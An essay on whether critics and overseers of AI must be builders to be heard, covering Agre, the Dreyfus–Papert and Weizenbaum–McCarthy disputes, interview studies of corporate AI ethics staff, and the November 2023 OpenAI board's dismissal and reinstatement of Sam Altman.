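When Agre was a student, most AI researchers assumed that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. Agre filled notebooks with detailed accounts of washing the dishes and taking out the rubbish, and came to think that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings. Colleagues told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anybody else's. He tried to meet this demand with a program called RA, which moved simulated blocks around and reasoned afresh at each moment about what to do. His fellow student David Chapman, with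 some help from Agre, wrote another called Pengi, which played a video game featuring a cartoon penguin.

Both programs ran, but they did not settle the argument. Agre later saw that he and Chapman had kept an old assumption without noticing, since each program had an overhead view of its world, which a person washing dishes does not have. Colleagues could also say that the programs contained nothing new. Researchers used "planning" narrowly when they wrote code but very broadly when they argued, so they could describe almost any orderly behaviour as carrying out a plan. In effect, anyone asked for an alternative had to express disagreement with the field's language in that same language, which Agre thought was nearly impossible.

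Other researchers later cited the Pengi paper widely, and programs that improvise became an established line of research. Agre partly credited timing. The US military had grown interested in autonomous battlefield robots, and its research agency and the AI community soon agreed that they needed programs able to cope with changing surroundings. He could not tell how far his own work had followed the same shift in military thinking. This roughly fits the power explanation, in which colleagues take up an idea once a funder wants it, but Pengi may simply have impressed them.

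The laboratory was patient with Agre before he had built either program, which fits the membership claim better. Students whom MIT considered "smart" could follow odd interests for years, and a foundation that supported military research paid for much of his graduate education. He used some of his funded time to read philosophy and literary theory. The laboratory would probably have given an outsider with the same doubts much less time. As a member, though, Agre had absorbed the field's methods so thoroughly that at first he could read philosophy only as a description of some mechanism, and he had to struggle to stop. If technical training often has this effect, a firm that accepts only builders as overseers will have overseers who find some criticisms hard even to understand.

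Agre was recalling a dispute he took part in, and one person's memory is not enough to establish how often critics got the answers he describes. He is more believable because Forsythe, who had no theory of planning to defend, found much the same idea of work among the builders of expert systems. Neither could observe how the same criticism would have been received from someone with a different record.

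### The philosopher who lost at chess

Brey (2001) relates that Dreyfus came to AI through his students at MIT, who told him that the computer had made the theories he taught obsolete. He later wrote "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where Paul Armer had hired him. Armer expected an impartial critic and was surprised to receive an attack on the foundations of the field. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer delayed the paper but decided that disliking its conclusion did not justify withholding it.

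Dreyfus argued that AI had stagnated after some early success, and that digital computers could not do the kinds of thinking that people do without following rules. The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. In his memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert accused Dreyfus, with a good deal of evidence, of knowing nothing about the technical issues, which is a different charge from having built nothing.

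Some of Papert's criticism of Dreyfus is damaging. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert pointed out that even with only five legal moves in each position, fewer than checkers usually has, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. A colleague of Dreyfus's had relied on the figure and repeated the mistake.

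Dreyfus had also made fun of a robot that took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that the time had fallen by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press. This is the knowledge claim at its most convincing. Papert thought it took technical judgement to distinguish a difficulty that puts a whole project in doubt from one that any project meets.

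But Papert did not think a person had to build whole systems to have this judgement. He compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers had built and flown entire aeroplanes. By the 1960s, he wrote, people who could not have constructed an aeroplane were solving the problems of supersonic airliners. He wanted critics to have some real technical knowledge, less than contributory expertise in the whole field but much more than Dreyfus had.

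The best-known episode in the dispute began when Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers then printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and not predicting anything. Papert answered, fairly, that such a remark was pointless unless it was meant to suggest something about the future.

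Some of the hostility toward Dreyfus had little to do with his arguments. In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier reports that Weizenbaum remembered being the only member of the AI community who would be seen having lunch with Dreyfus. Crevier also thought that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if he had been less aggressive. This supports the process explanation, though a politer tone would not have corrected Dreyfus's mistake about checkers.

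Hubert Dreyfus was wrong to predict that significant progress in the harder kinds of thinking would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers now translate languages, recognise faces and beat any person at chess. But he was largely right that researchers would not achieve this by writing down rules and symbols. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a later essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, contrasts that approach with attempts to model the brain. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which descend from those attempts.

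Papert had dismissed people as "romantic" for hoping that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Neural networks now start with random connection strengths and acquire their abilities through training, which is uncomfortably close to what he was mocking. He was right, however, that Dreyfus should have asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares the recent enthusiasm for Dreyfus as a prophet to a conspiracy theory. That is harsh, but people who quote him now do tend to leave out what he said about digital computers. Papert's skill made him very good at finding errors in Dreyfus's writing but does not seem to have made him much better at forecasting which kind of AI would succeed.

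### The programmer who objected

Weizenbaum could not be dismissed as an amateur, because he had written ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It was a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. Its reception shocked him. According to the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to it in private, and therapists suggested using automated therapy programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some tasks, even if they can.

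Weizenbaum avoided Dreyfus's main mistake. He saw no way to set an upper bound on how intelligent a computer might become, and wrote that it would be wrong to call something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it. He objected to computer therapy because he thought it would teach patients to see themselves as objects, and he considered whether a program could relieve their symptoms a separate question.

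John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, titled *An Unreasonable Book*. Weizenbaum (1976) answered its charges one by one in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy had repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned readers that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. He called one of its moral statements "menacing" because he believed that only a priesthood could apply it to particular cases. He also asked Weizenbaum to show him a way to knowledge besides science. After receiving the reply, McCarthy drafted a message to Edward Fredkin, another computer scientist, to check whether Weizenbaum had told the truth about having permission to quote a memo.

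In the remarks that Weizenbaum quotes, McCarthy questioned Weizenbaum's politics and honesty, much as Gieryn's theory predicts, but never his knowledge of computers. McCarthy may also have been sincerely worried. Weizenbaum had called some research immoral in his book without saying clearly who would decide, and a scientist could reasonably fear that officials would one day use such arguments against work they disliked.

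Weizenbaum's record did help him with other readers. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called him "a leading computer scientist" and took the book as a challenge to sharpen people's moral criteria. Buchanan built expert systems at Stanford himself, so this was more than an outsider's courtesy. Others in the field felt that harsh accusations against AI researchers had obscured some important concerns. When the book came out in Britain in the 1980s, Wood's *Idle Worship*, a review for a computer magazine, mentioned Weizenbaum's career in computers since 1950 and introduced him as "a heavyweight by anybody's standards", an opening few reviewers would have given Dreyfus.

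Weizenbaum's record of building things earned him more respect than Dreyfus received, but it did not protect him from attack or persuade McCarthy. The comparison is imperfect because the two men faced different opponents and made different criticisms. Dreyfus said the researchers would fail, while Weizenbaum said some of them should not try, which many people would find more insulting.

Some of Weizenbaum's fears now look well founded. He expected governments to use speech recognition for eavesdropping, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was using it on telephone calls. More recently, in a reaction similar to those of ELIZA's first users, OpenAI's head of safety posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT's voice mode. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*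 opens with this episode.

Weizenbaum could not see how a therapy program could cure anyone in any reasonable sense of the word. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial in which people with depression or anxiety who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. That result counts against him if a cure means fewer symptoms. It leaves open his worry about how such treatment affects people's idea of themselves, because symptom scores do not measure that.

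Neither critic had any power over research budgets. Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who had once directed Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, was not an AI researcher either, but the Science Research Council, which funded British universities, had asked for his opinion. His 1973 report was severe. McCarthy argued against him in a televised debate, and AI researchers complained that he had misunderstood their subject, but British funding for AI still fell sharply. The council would hardly have commissioned the report if it didn't already have doubts, so Lighthill may only have given it a reason to act. Still, his lack of experience in AI mattered very little once the funders agreed with him, as we would expect from the power explanation.

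### What a working system can settle

AI researchers had good reasons for asking to see a program. Anybody can claim that a machine will never do something, and one working machine is enough to prove them wrong. Greenblatt's program rebutted Dreyfus on chess more effectively than any essay could have. A young field that took every philosophical objection seriously might never have built anything, and asking for results is an easy way to decide whom to listen to.

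The test can also be fairer to unfashionable people than reputation is. Neural networks were out of favour for long periods. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered one in a contest to recognise objects in photographs and got about 15% wrong, against 26% for the next-best team. Much of the field changed its mind within a few years. Such contests use benchmarks, which are shared tests with a numerical score. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) credits benchmarks with giving AI clear signals of progress and letting it absorb new talent quickly. The paper also blames them for discouraging researchers from exploring much beyond making models bigger.

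How fair it is to ask critics to build something depends on their criticism. Agre said there was a better way to build AI, so it was reasonable to ask him for a program, even if his colleagues were then too quick to call it nothing new. Dreyfus argued that there were things programs could not do, and nobody can show that by writing a program. It was much fairer to ask him exactly where the limits lay, as Papert did. Weizenbaum questioned whether anyone should use a therapy program, and writing an excellent one would not have helped him answer that.

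The old norm seems to survive in part. *Abstracted Away* (2026) argues that ideas about who counts as a "real" AI researcher still suppress criticism, especially of prestigious, heavily funded work. It relies on vignettes, including one about a university assignment whose marking scheme required students to discard "noisy" data, so they could not question that step. Vignettes can show how the pressure works but not how common it is. Outsiders can feel the pressure too. In Cybernetic Forests' *The Computer Science Fetish*, an AI critic admits he had hoped that someone with "real credentials" would approve of what he had to say.

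The demand that critics produce a working system suits questions of safety much less well than questions of capability. Building a program that plays good chess proves that it can be done. But a chatbot that has given a thousand harmless answers may still give a dangerous one, and a single dangerous answer can be enough to show that it is unsafe. On safety, the builder therefore has to defend a claim that something will never happen, as Dreyfus once did about computers, while the critic needs only one counterexample. Knowing how the system works helps a great deal in finding one, but the critic does not have to build a rival system first.

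Firms could adapt the old rule and tell safety critics to demonstrate a failure or keep quiet. That would be reasonable for faults that testers can provoke easily and in private. But for failures that would injure many people the first time they happened, it would mean waiting for the injuries. Engineers may also ask an overseer who wants to delay a release what the alternative is, as Agre's colleagues asked him. The overseer does not need to invent one, because the firm can keep testing or keep selling its existing model.

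## Interviews with ethics and safety staff inside technology firms

Many of the people who raise ethical objections inside large technology firms have built software themselves. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who handled ethical problems, officially or on their own initiative, at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Owning Ethics* calls them "ethics owners", because employees at these companies say that a person "owns" whatever they are responsible for. Most had strong backgrounds in computer science, a few had degrees in business or social science, and one came from the humanities.

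Technical backgrounds did not protect these staff much. One woman had worked in engineering and management for decades, and engineers still tried to provoke her on Twitter. At the meetings the researchers attended, ethics owners nearly always discussed how hard it was to make ethical work count in annual staff reviews, which rewarded revenue, launches and clicks. A technical background may still have helped. The researchers had no similar group without one for comparison, and people without one may never have been hired for these jobs.

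Technical skill mattered most when someone had to decide whether a feared harm could happen. Engineers sometimes made that decision based on what the application could do, and were then free to dismiss the worry as unrealistic. Technical knowledge helps in judging whether a system stores enough data to identify a person, but much less in judging what a violent husband might do with that data. Metcalf and colleagues connect this reliance on engineers' judgment to a belief in meritocracy, which treats success in one field as evidence of a general ability that will be useful in any other. The ethics owners partly shared this belief, and spoke of hiring "the best people" from "top schools".

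### Influence in place of authority

Ethics staff usually have to persuade people over whom they have no authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may underrepresent those with the most to lose.

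The ethics staff found their colleagues mostly friendly, but they had no authority to order a change before a launch, and often no budget. They relied on personal influence instead. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, found out who a product team listened to before he presented his results to the team. Another, called Ayesha, had to message engineers often enough to get answers, but not so often that she became a nuisance.

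The bluntest refusal came from Siva, a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva objected to the team's size, not to anyone's career. Other colleagues mostly said they had no time because they had to launch.

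This fits the power explanation better than the credibility one. Senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind, and product teams advanced their careers by meeting those dates. But people seldom tell a colleague to her face that she is unqualified, so interviews with ethics staff will tend to miss their colleagues' doubts about their credibility.

An ethics worker whose influence depends on a few sympathetic engineers has to start again when the company moves them, whereas someone with a formal right to review a product keeps that right. One interviewee had three managers during a three-month internship because the company kept rearranging its teams.

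Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that much of the anger at ethics reviews came from their timing. Teams often asked for advice after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Staff reported much better experiences when they joined at the design stage, which is evidence for the process explanation. They had no power to make teams come earlier, but a few worked at firms where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve anything classed as a sensitive use.

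For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics in industry. The interviewees were trying to replace one-off advice with standard processes and tools that many teams could reuse. A formal step before release helps an ethics team because every product team then has to deal with it, including those that would never have asked for advice. But the ethics staff still had no authority over the product and had to negotiate what happened next.

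Ethics staff made more progress when they presented ethics as preparation for regulation or as part of product quality. Kate, in Ali's study, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. But neither argument helps much when a product is legal and does exactly what its designers wanted. Emanuel Moss, who worked on *Owning Ethics*, said in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) that many of the most stubborn social effects of technology come from such products. Several of Ali's interviewees described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature.

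### What had changed by 2026

Most of these interviews took place before 2024, and firms have since become more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers tested for unfairness because of a public scandal or because one keen colleague insisted, and some discovered bias by accident. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, in-house testing procedures and steering committees. At some firms, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which is close to what the ethics owners of 2019 wanted.

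Responsible AI work still lacks backing, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, mention that firms support it less than they support building and launching products. Job titles, committees and forms evidently do not guarantee that staff have the power to stop anything.

Deng and colleagues know the field well, but they have all done studies in it themselves and five of the nine work at Microsoft, which may incline them to see progress. Much of their evidence also compares different people at different firms. One study they cite avoids this problem by drawing on interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who thought that people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously over that time. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so this research is much more useful for describing how ethics work feels than for establishing what makes it succeed.

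Ali's interviewees thought that power lay with product managers, who decide what a team works on and when, but newer research suggests that this power is limited. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied product managers through 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in several countries. The managers compared themselves to guardrails, which uphold standards set by someone more senior, rather than gatekeepers, who could decide ethical questions independently. They could review their own team's work or protect users' data without asking permission, but they needed support from above to commission an audit or delay a product.

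Ethics staff therefore point to product managers, who point to their superiors. The managers may be right, or they may be playing down their own power because that is more comfortable. The survey gives their account some support. Where leaders had committed themselves to responsible AI or the firm had adopted principles, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times as likely. If that figure compares odds, as is usual with the statistical method used, it is equivalent to a rise from one team in ten following a practice to about six in ten, a smaller but still large difference. However, the same people reported both their leaders' actions and their own, so managers who like their employer may have given rosy answers to both questions.

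Engineers' opinion of their employer may also affect whether they accept its ethics programme. Kim (2025), in *The Internal Effects of Corporate "Tech Ethics"*, interviewed 32 technology professionals at large American firms. Those who trusted the company's ethics programme tended to think that the company had dealt properly with its scandals and that their own work met high standards. Those who doubted it were more uneasy about their work and more disillusioned with their profession. Trust in the programme may lead people to think well of the company, or thinking well of the company may lead them to trust the programme. In the second case, an ethics team with excellent engineers could still lack legitimacy among staff who distrust management, and hiring more engineers would not help.

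### Making tools that builders use

Ethics staff who cannot give orders can gain standing fairly reliably by making something engineers will use. Some staff in Ali's study concentrated on automated tests and made them as easy to run as possible, so that more product teams would adopt them. Deng and colleagues found that before 2022 few practitioners knew of the free software for measuring fairness or explaining a model's output, but that by 2023 many were using and adapting it.

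Widder helps to explain why tools raise a person's standing. Between early 2021 and late 2023 he interviewed 75 people, including engineers, researchers, open-source contributors and activists. When he asked which tasks they considered chores, they most often named the paperwork before a release, including ethics questionnaires and model cards (short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it fails). One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product and then had to do them for every product that followed. The formal process got the ethics work done without making anyone respect it.

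Another engineer disliked model cards because two people could fill in the same card differently. His team wrote software to calculate as much of the card as possible, and he was not sure the task needed a person at all. Once a program produces the card, the work looks like engineering, and whoever wrote the program has built something. This partly satisfies the demand for a working system that Agre faced at MIT, without anyone having to build a rival AI. A tool also addresses Siva's objection, because it can check far more products than a small team and still works after the company reorganizes its staff.

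Bank risk managers are a useful comparison because they too advise people who would often rather get on with business. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, followed risk managers at two British banks for five years, studying how they built personal connections with decision makers and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the researchers call toolmaking. In a 2013 article for managers, the same researchers called the banks by the pseudonyms Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had similar formal standing, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. The researchers attributed Saxon's greater influence to toolmaking and other skills, such as explaining difficult material to decision makers in person.

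Two banks are too few to establish a rule, but if both groups had about the same formal power, the difference between the banks is hard to attribute to it. Bank regulators also expect a bank to have a risk function and take an interest in what it does. Few ethics teams have had that kind of support, so the comparison makes their position look stronger than it is in this respect. One of Ali's interviewees complained that neither the law nor the research was clear enough to show what a firm had to do.

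Workplace safety professionals are in a similar position, as they usually advise the line managers who make the decisions. David Provan, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae reviewed research on these professionals in 2017 and grouped the factors that shape their role as institutional, relational or individual. A safety adviser's role therefore depends on their place in the organisation and their relationships with managers, as well as on what they know. Safety advisers can at least point to health and safety law and to the previous year's accidents when they speak to a manager.

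If an overseer designs a test that engineers can run without help, the firm may decide that it no longer needs the overseer. Engineers may also run the test badly. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, data scientists trusted charts that they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Overseers therefore have reason to stay involved after handing over a tool, so that someone notices when a reassuring chart is wrong.

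### Concerns that do not come as numbers

Widder worries most about concerns that no tool measures. He interviewed a woman of colour who worked on a virtual-reality product that gave every user white hands. She asked her team to offer other skin colours and to allow for users with one hand. She first cited research on how inclusive products attract customers. When that failed, she explained that the white hands bothered her when she used the product. She did not press harder, in case colleagues put her concern down to her being a woman of colour. The team told her that nobody had asked for such features, and it made the hands grey.

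Widder argues that ethics gains standing when people present it as objective measurement, and that complaints from personal experience lose standing to the same extent. The interviews support the first claim well and give several examples of the second. They cannot show that the loss is as large as the gain, and the virtual-reality developer's team might have ignored her anyway.

A firm's measurements also leave some people out. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, point out that companies have information about the people who use their products but not about the other people those products affect. One of Widder's interviewees gave the example of a street vendor who sold juice in a busy square until delivery apps took away the trade. She felt that the AI ethics discussion she had joined had no room for such a case. The vendor might never appear in an app's data, so all of the company's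 figures could improve while the square lost its customers.

The people who ask for numbers can also set the standard of proof so high that nobody meets it. The intern with three managers had to look for evidence that his company's platform was causing harm in the outside world. He thought that to persuade the company to slow the platform down, his team would have needed to show that carrying on would lose more money than slowing down. The company's data systems were poorly suited to such research, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company carried on as before, although nobody had asked the product team to prove that the platform was harmless.

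A good reply to Widder is that measurement lets other people check a concern. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. A company could hardly dismiss this as one woman's sensitivity, and witnesses later cited the research before the US Congress. Widder himself calls such documentation crucial and powerful. A firm also receives many complaints, some mistaken, and needs a way to tell which ones matter to many users.

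Gender Shades grew out of Buolamwini's discovery that face-tracking software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She knew from this where to look, and the paper's measurements showed how far the problem extended. The virtual-reality team could have done something similar by asking a few hundred users about the hands. Nobody was interested enough to do this, and the developer could not get anyone interested without evidence of demand.

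Even with good measurements, someone has to decide which test of fairness to use. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A model accepts 40 of the qualified men, 20 of the qualified women and nobody else. One common test, equal opportunity, compares the share of qualified people accepted from each group. The share is 80% for both, so the model passes. Another test, disparate impact, compares the share of all applicants accepted from each group. The model accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. It fails this test, because American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

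Ali's interviewees met engineers who saw a fairness tool and just wanted to know whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. They cannot calculate which test to use, because the choice depends on what the firm owes applicants and on who decided that only 25 of the women were qualified. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often do not understand how the two tests differ. They also cite a study in which many practitioners ran every test in the software and tried to justify the model with the tests they picked.

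Finance offers a warning about relying too much on numbers. Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, note that sophisticated quantitative risk models failed during the global financial crisis. They still defend risk management as a way to reveal dangers, and argue that doing it well allows firms to take on riskier projects. Widder would also keep using numbers, but recommends "humble technical practices" that make clear what a measurement cannot show. For example, a model card could list the groups that nobody tested and any complaints not yet followed up.

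It seems right for a firm to ask for measurements before accepting a concern as sound, but wrong to ask for them before investigating it. Asking that early favours whoever controls the data and the budget, who is rarely the person raising the concern.

### Whether technical training and membership help

None of these studies compared ethics staff who had equal powers but different training, so they test the membership claim only loosely. If a technical background were enough to make colleagues accept an overseer, the ethics owners of 2019 should have had an easier time than they did. But not understanding the technology is a handicap. Deng and colleagues found that people with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn principles into instructions that engineers could follow, while engineers could not explain the results of a fairness test to managers and lawyers.

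People who can talk to both sides may do best. Kate learned as much of each company's jargon as she could before she approached a product team, a modest version of what Collins did among the physicists. *Solving AI ethics?* (Gamerdinger and Willers, 2025) examines how the European Union's general principles for AI became guidelines for the insurance industry. The process gave power to a professional group that others recognised as expert in both technology and ethics, and the group used the work to strengthen its own position in the industry. This suggests that hybrid experts may not be neutral, although experts with only one kind of training also look after their own interests.

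Even people with technical training may not be accepted as members of the technical group. The machine-learning engineer who had to do all her team's release paperwork had a master's degree and the job title of AI engineer. Ali and colleagues concluded that staff from marginalised groups took greater risks when they spoke up, and many of their interviewees mentioned Gebru, whose technical record did not prevent her departure from Google. Ayesha, a Black PhD student, said that some of the hostility she met in professional settings reminded her of racist threads on Reddit, and that she had to respond diplomatically. These accounts suggest that women and minorities gain less from the same credentials, but they come from small samples of people who had reasons to talk about the problem.

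A larger survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It covered 217 people who worked on software in many countries. Of the 123 who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, 61% felt the employer valued their opinions on such matters. Women were more likely to feel this than men, and Black respondents more likely than White ones. Black and South Asian respondents were also more likely than White respondents to say their comments had influenced the product.

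The sample makes these results hard to interpret. More than half of the respondents were either White men from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) or Black women from the Global South, with 62 and 61 people in each group respectively, so differences between men and women in this survey are largely differences between regions as well. Women from the Global South also differed from women from the Global North on whether comments had influenced the product, so region or workplace may matter more than gender. The respondents were also mostly ordinary developers, testers and data scientists, and a company may welcome a developer's opinion but still resent an overseer who tries to delay a launch.

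Olson and colleagues asked people whether they felt valued, and participants in the interview studies described their working lives. A better test would be to count how many recommendations product teams adopted from ethics staff with similar training and powers at one firm. Firms that now require a formal review before release may already have the records for this.

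## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, and the later testimony

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was returning, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Few firms publish the details of disputes between their overseers and builders, but many of the people involved in this one later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

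When the directors dismissed Altman, they accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", in a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day. Many people remember the dismissal as a fight about AI safety, but the statement did not call any product dangerous. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the affair for the next board, also concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore mainly a test of whether overseers can remove a builder they no longer trust. It still bears on safety, because some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews, and a board cannot judge whether a product is safe if it cannot believe its chief executive's reports.

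### Five days in November

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board. The other four members voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Altman had a few minutes' warning. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had known nothing about the dismissal beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

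Over the weekend OpenAI's executives pressed for Altman's return. Sutskever later recalled that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, in which Anthropic's leaders would run the combined company. He disliked the idea and found the other directors "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. If he remembered this correctly, the directors were willing to hand OpenAI to other builders, so the dispute was not only between people who build AI and people who don't.

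By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an independent review of what had happened, which OpenAI announced the new directors would oversee.

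### The employees' letter

The employees' letter opens with the signatories' credentials as builders. They say they "have developed the best models and pushed the field to new frontiers" and that millions of people use what they built, according to the text printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end, they call the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

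Between these two points, however, the employees objected to how the board had dismissed Altman, to the replacement of Murati within two days, and to the lack of any written evidence after "many requests for specific facts". They inferred the directors' incompetence from these actions, and never complained that the directors had built nothing. They cited their own record of building to show why anybody should care if they left.

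The signatories also suggested two new directors: Taylor, an engineer who had helped create Google Maps, and Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman who had earlier served on OpenAI's board. Hurd was not known for building technology, so the signatories apparently did not require that of their overseers. They may have wanted him because they knew him, which would fit a looser form of the membership claim, in which an overseer can be "one of us" without being an engineer.

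The number of signatures rose from more than 500 in early reports to 747 by the end of Monday, out of about 770 employees (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Most of the signatories had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nobody has published what each signatory owned in 2023, but Joshua Achiam, a long-serving employee, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI was by then worth about ten times as much as in 2023, so his stake was probably worth far less when the letter circulated, though still a large sum by most people's standards.

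Employees could sign the letter without much fear of unemployment, although their shares were much less secure than their jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him. The signatories also worded the letter cautiously, writing only that they "may choose to resign". Some would presumably have stayed if the directors had held out, but the directors could not find out how many without risking the company.

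The stakes claim favours the employees here, because they stood to lose a great deal and the independent directors held no shares. But OpenAI had deliberately sought a majority of directors whom the company's value could not sway, so it is odd to treat their lack of a stake as a defect when they first used their independence. People outside the company, who could not sign the employees' letter, also had an interest in whether its chief executive told his board the truth.

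The 97% figure is also weaker evidence about the directors than it appears. Few of the 747 signers could have known what the directors knew, so Goldman's warning about believers who follow a leader applies. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Others may have signed because their colleagues had, or because they wanted to keep working together. The figure is a good measure of how much of the company the directors stood to lose.

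Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, attacked the directors' beliefs rather than their careers, which was another way of treating them as outsiders. He wrote that the affair had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence", and blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has many members who fear an AI catastrophe. The charge fits Toner better than the other directors. It explains little about the board's decision as a whole, because Sutskever and D'Angelo voted the same way, and the complaints that Sutskever had collected were mainly about how Altman treated his executives.

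### Four directors who voted the same way

The four directors dismissed the chief executive together, but they had very different records of building things. If such a record protects overseers, the directors with the strongest records should have fared best.

| Director | Record before the vote | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Helped to create the neural network that won the 2012 image contest; co-founded OpenAI and led its research | Changed sides, lost his board seat, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another AI company |
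| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora and ran it | Kept his seat and still held it in May 2026 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; director of OpenAI since 2018 | Resigned when Altman returned |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University; no product or company | Resigned when Altman returned; later led her research centre on an interim basis |

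D'Angelo and Toner fit the prediction, but Sutskever does not. Few people had a better claim to have built modern AI, yet the decision was reversed within a week although he had supported it. McCauley had worked in technology companies but still lost her seat. Running a well-known company may have helped D'Angelo in a way that building the technology did not help Sutskever.

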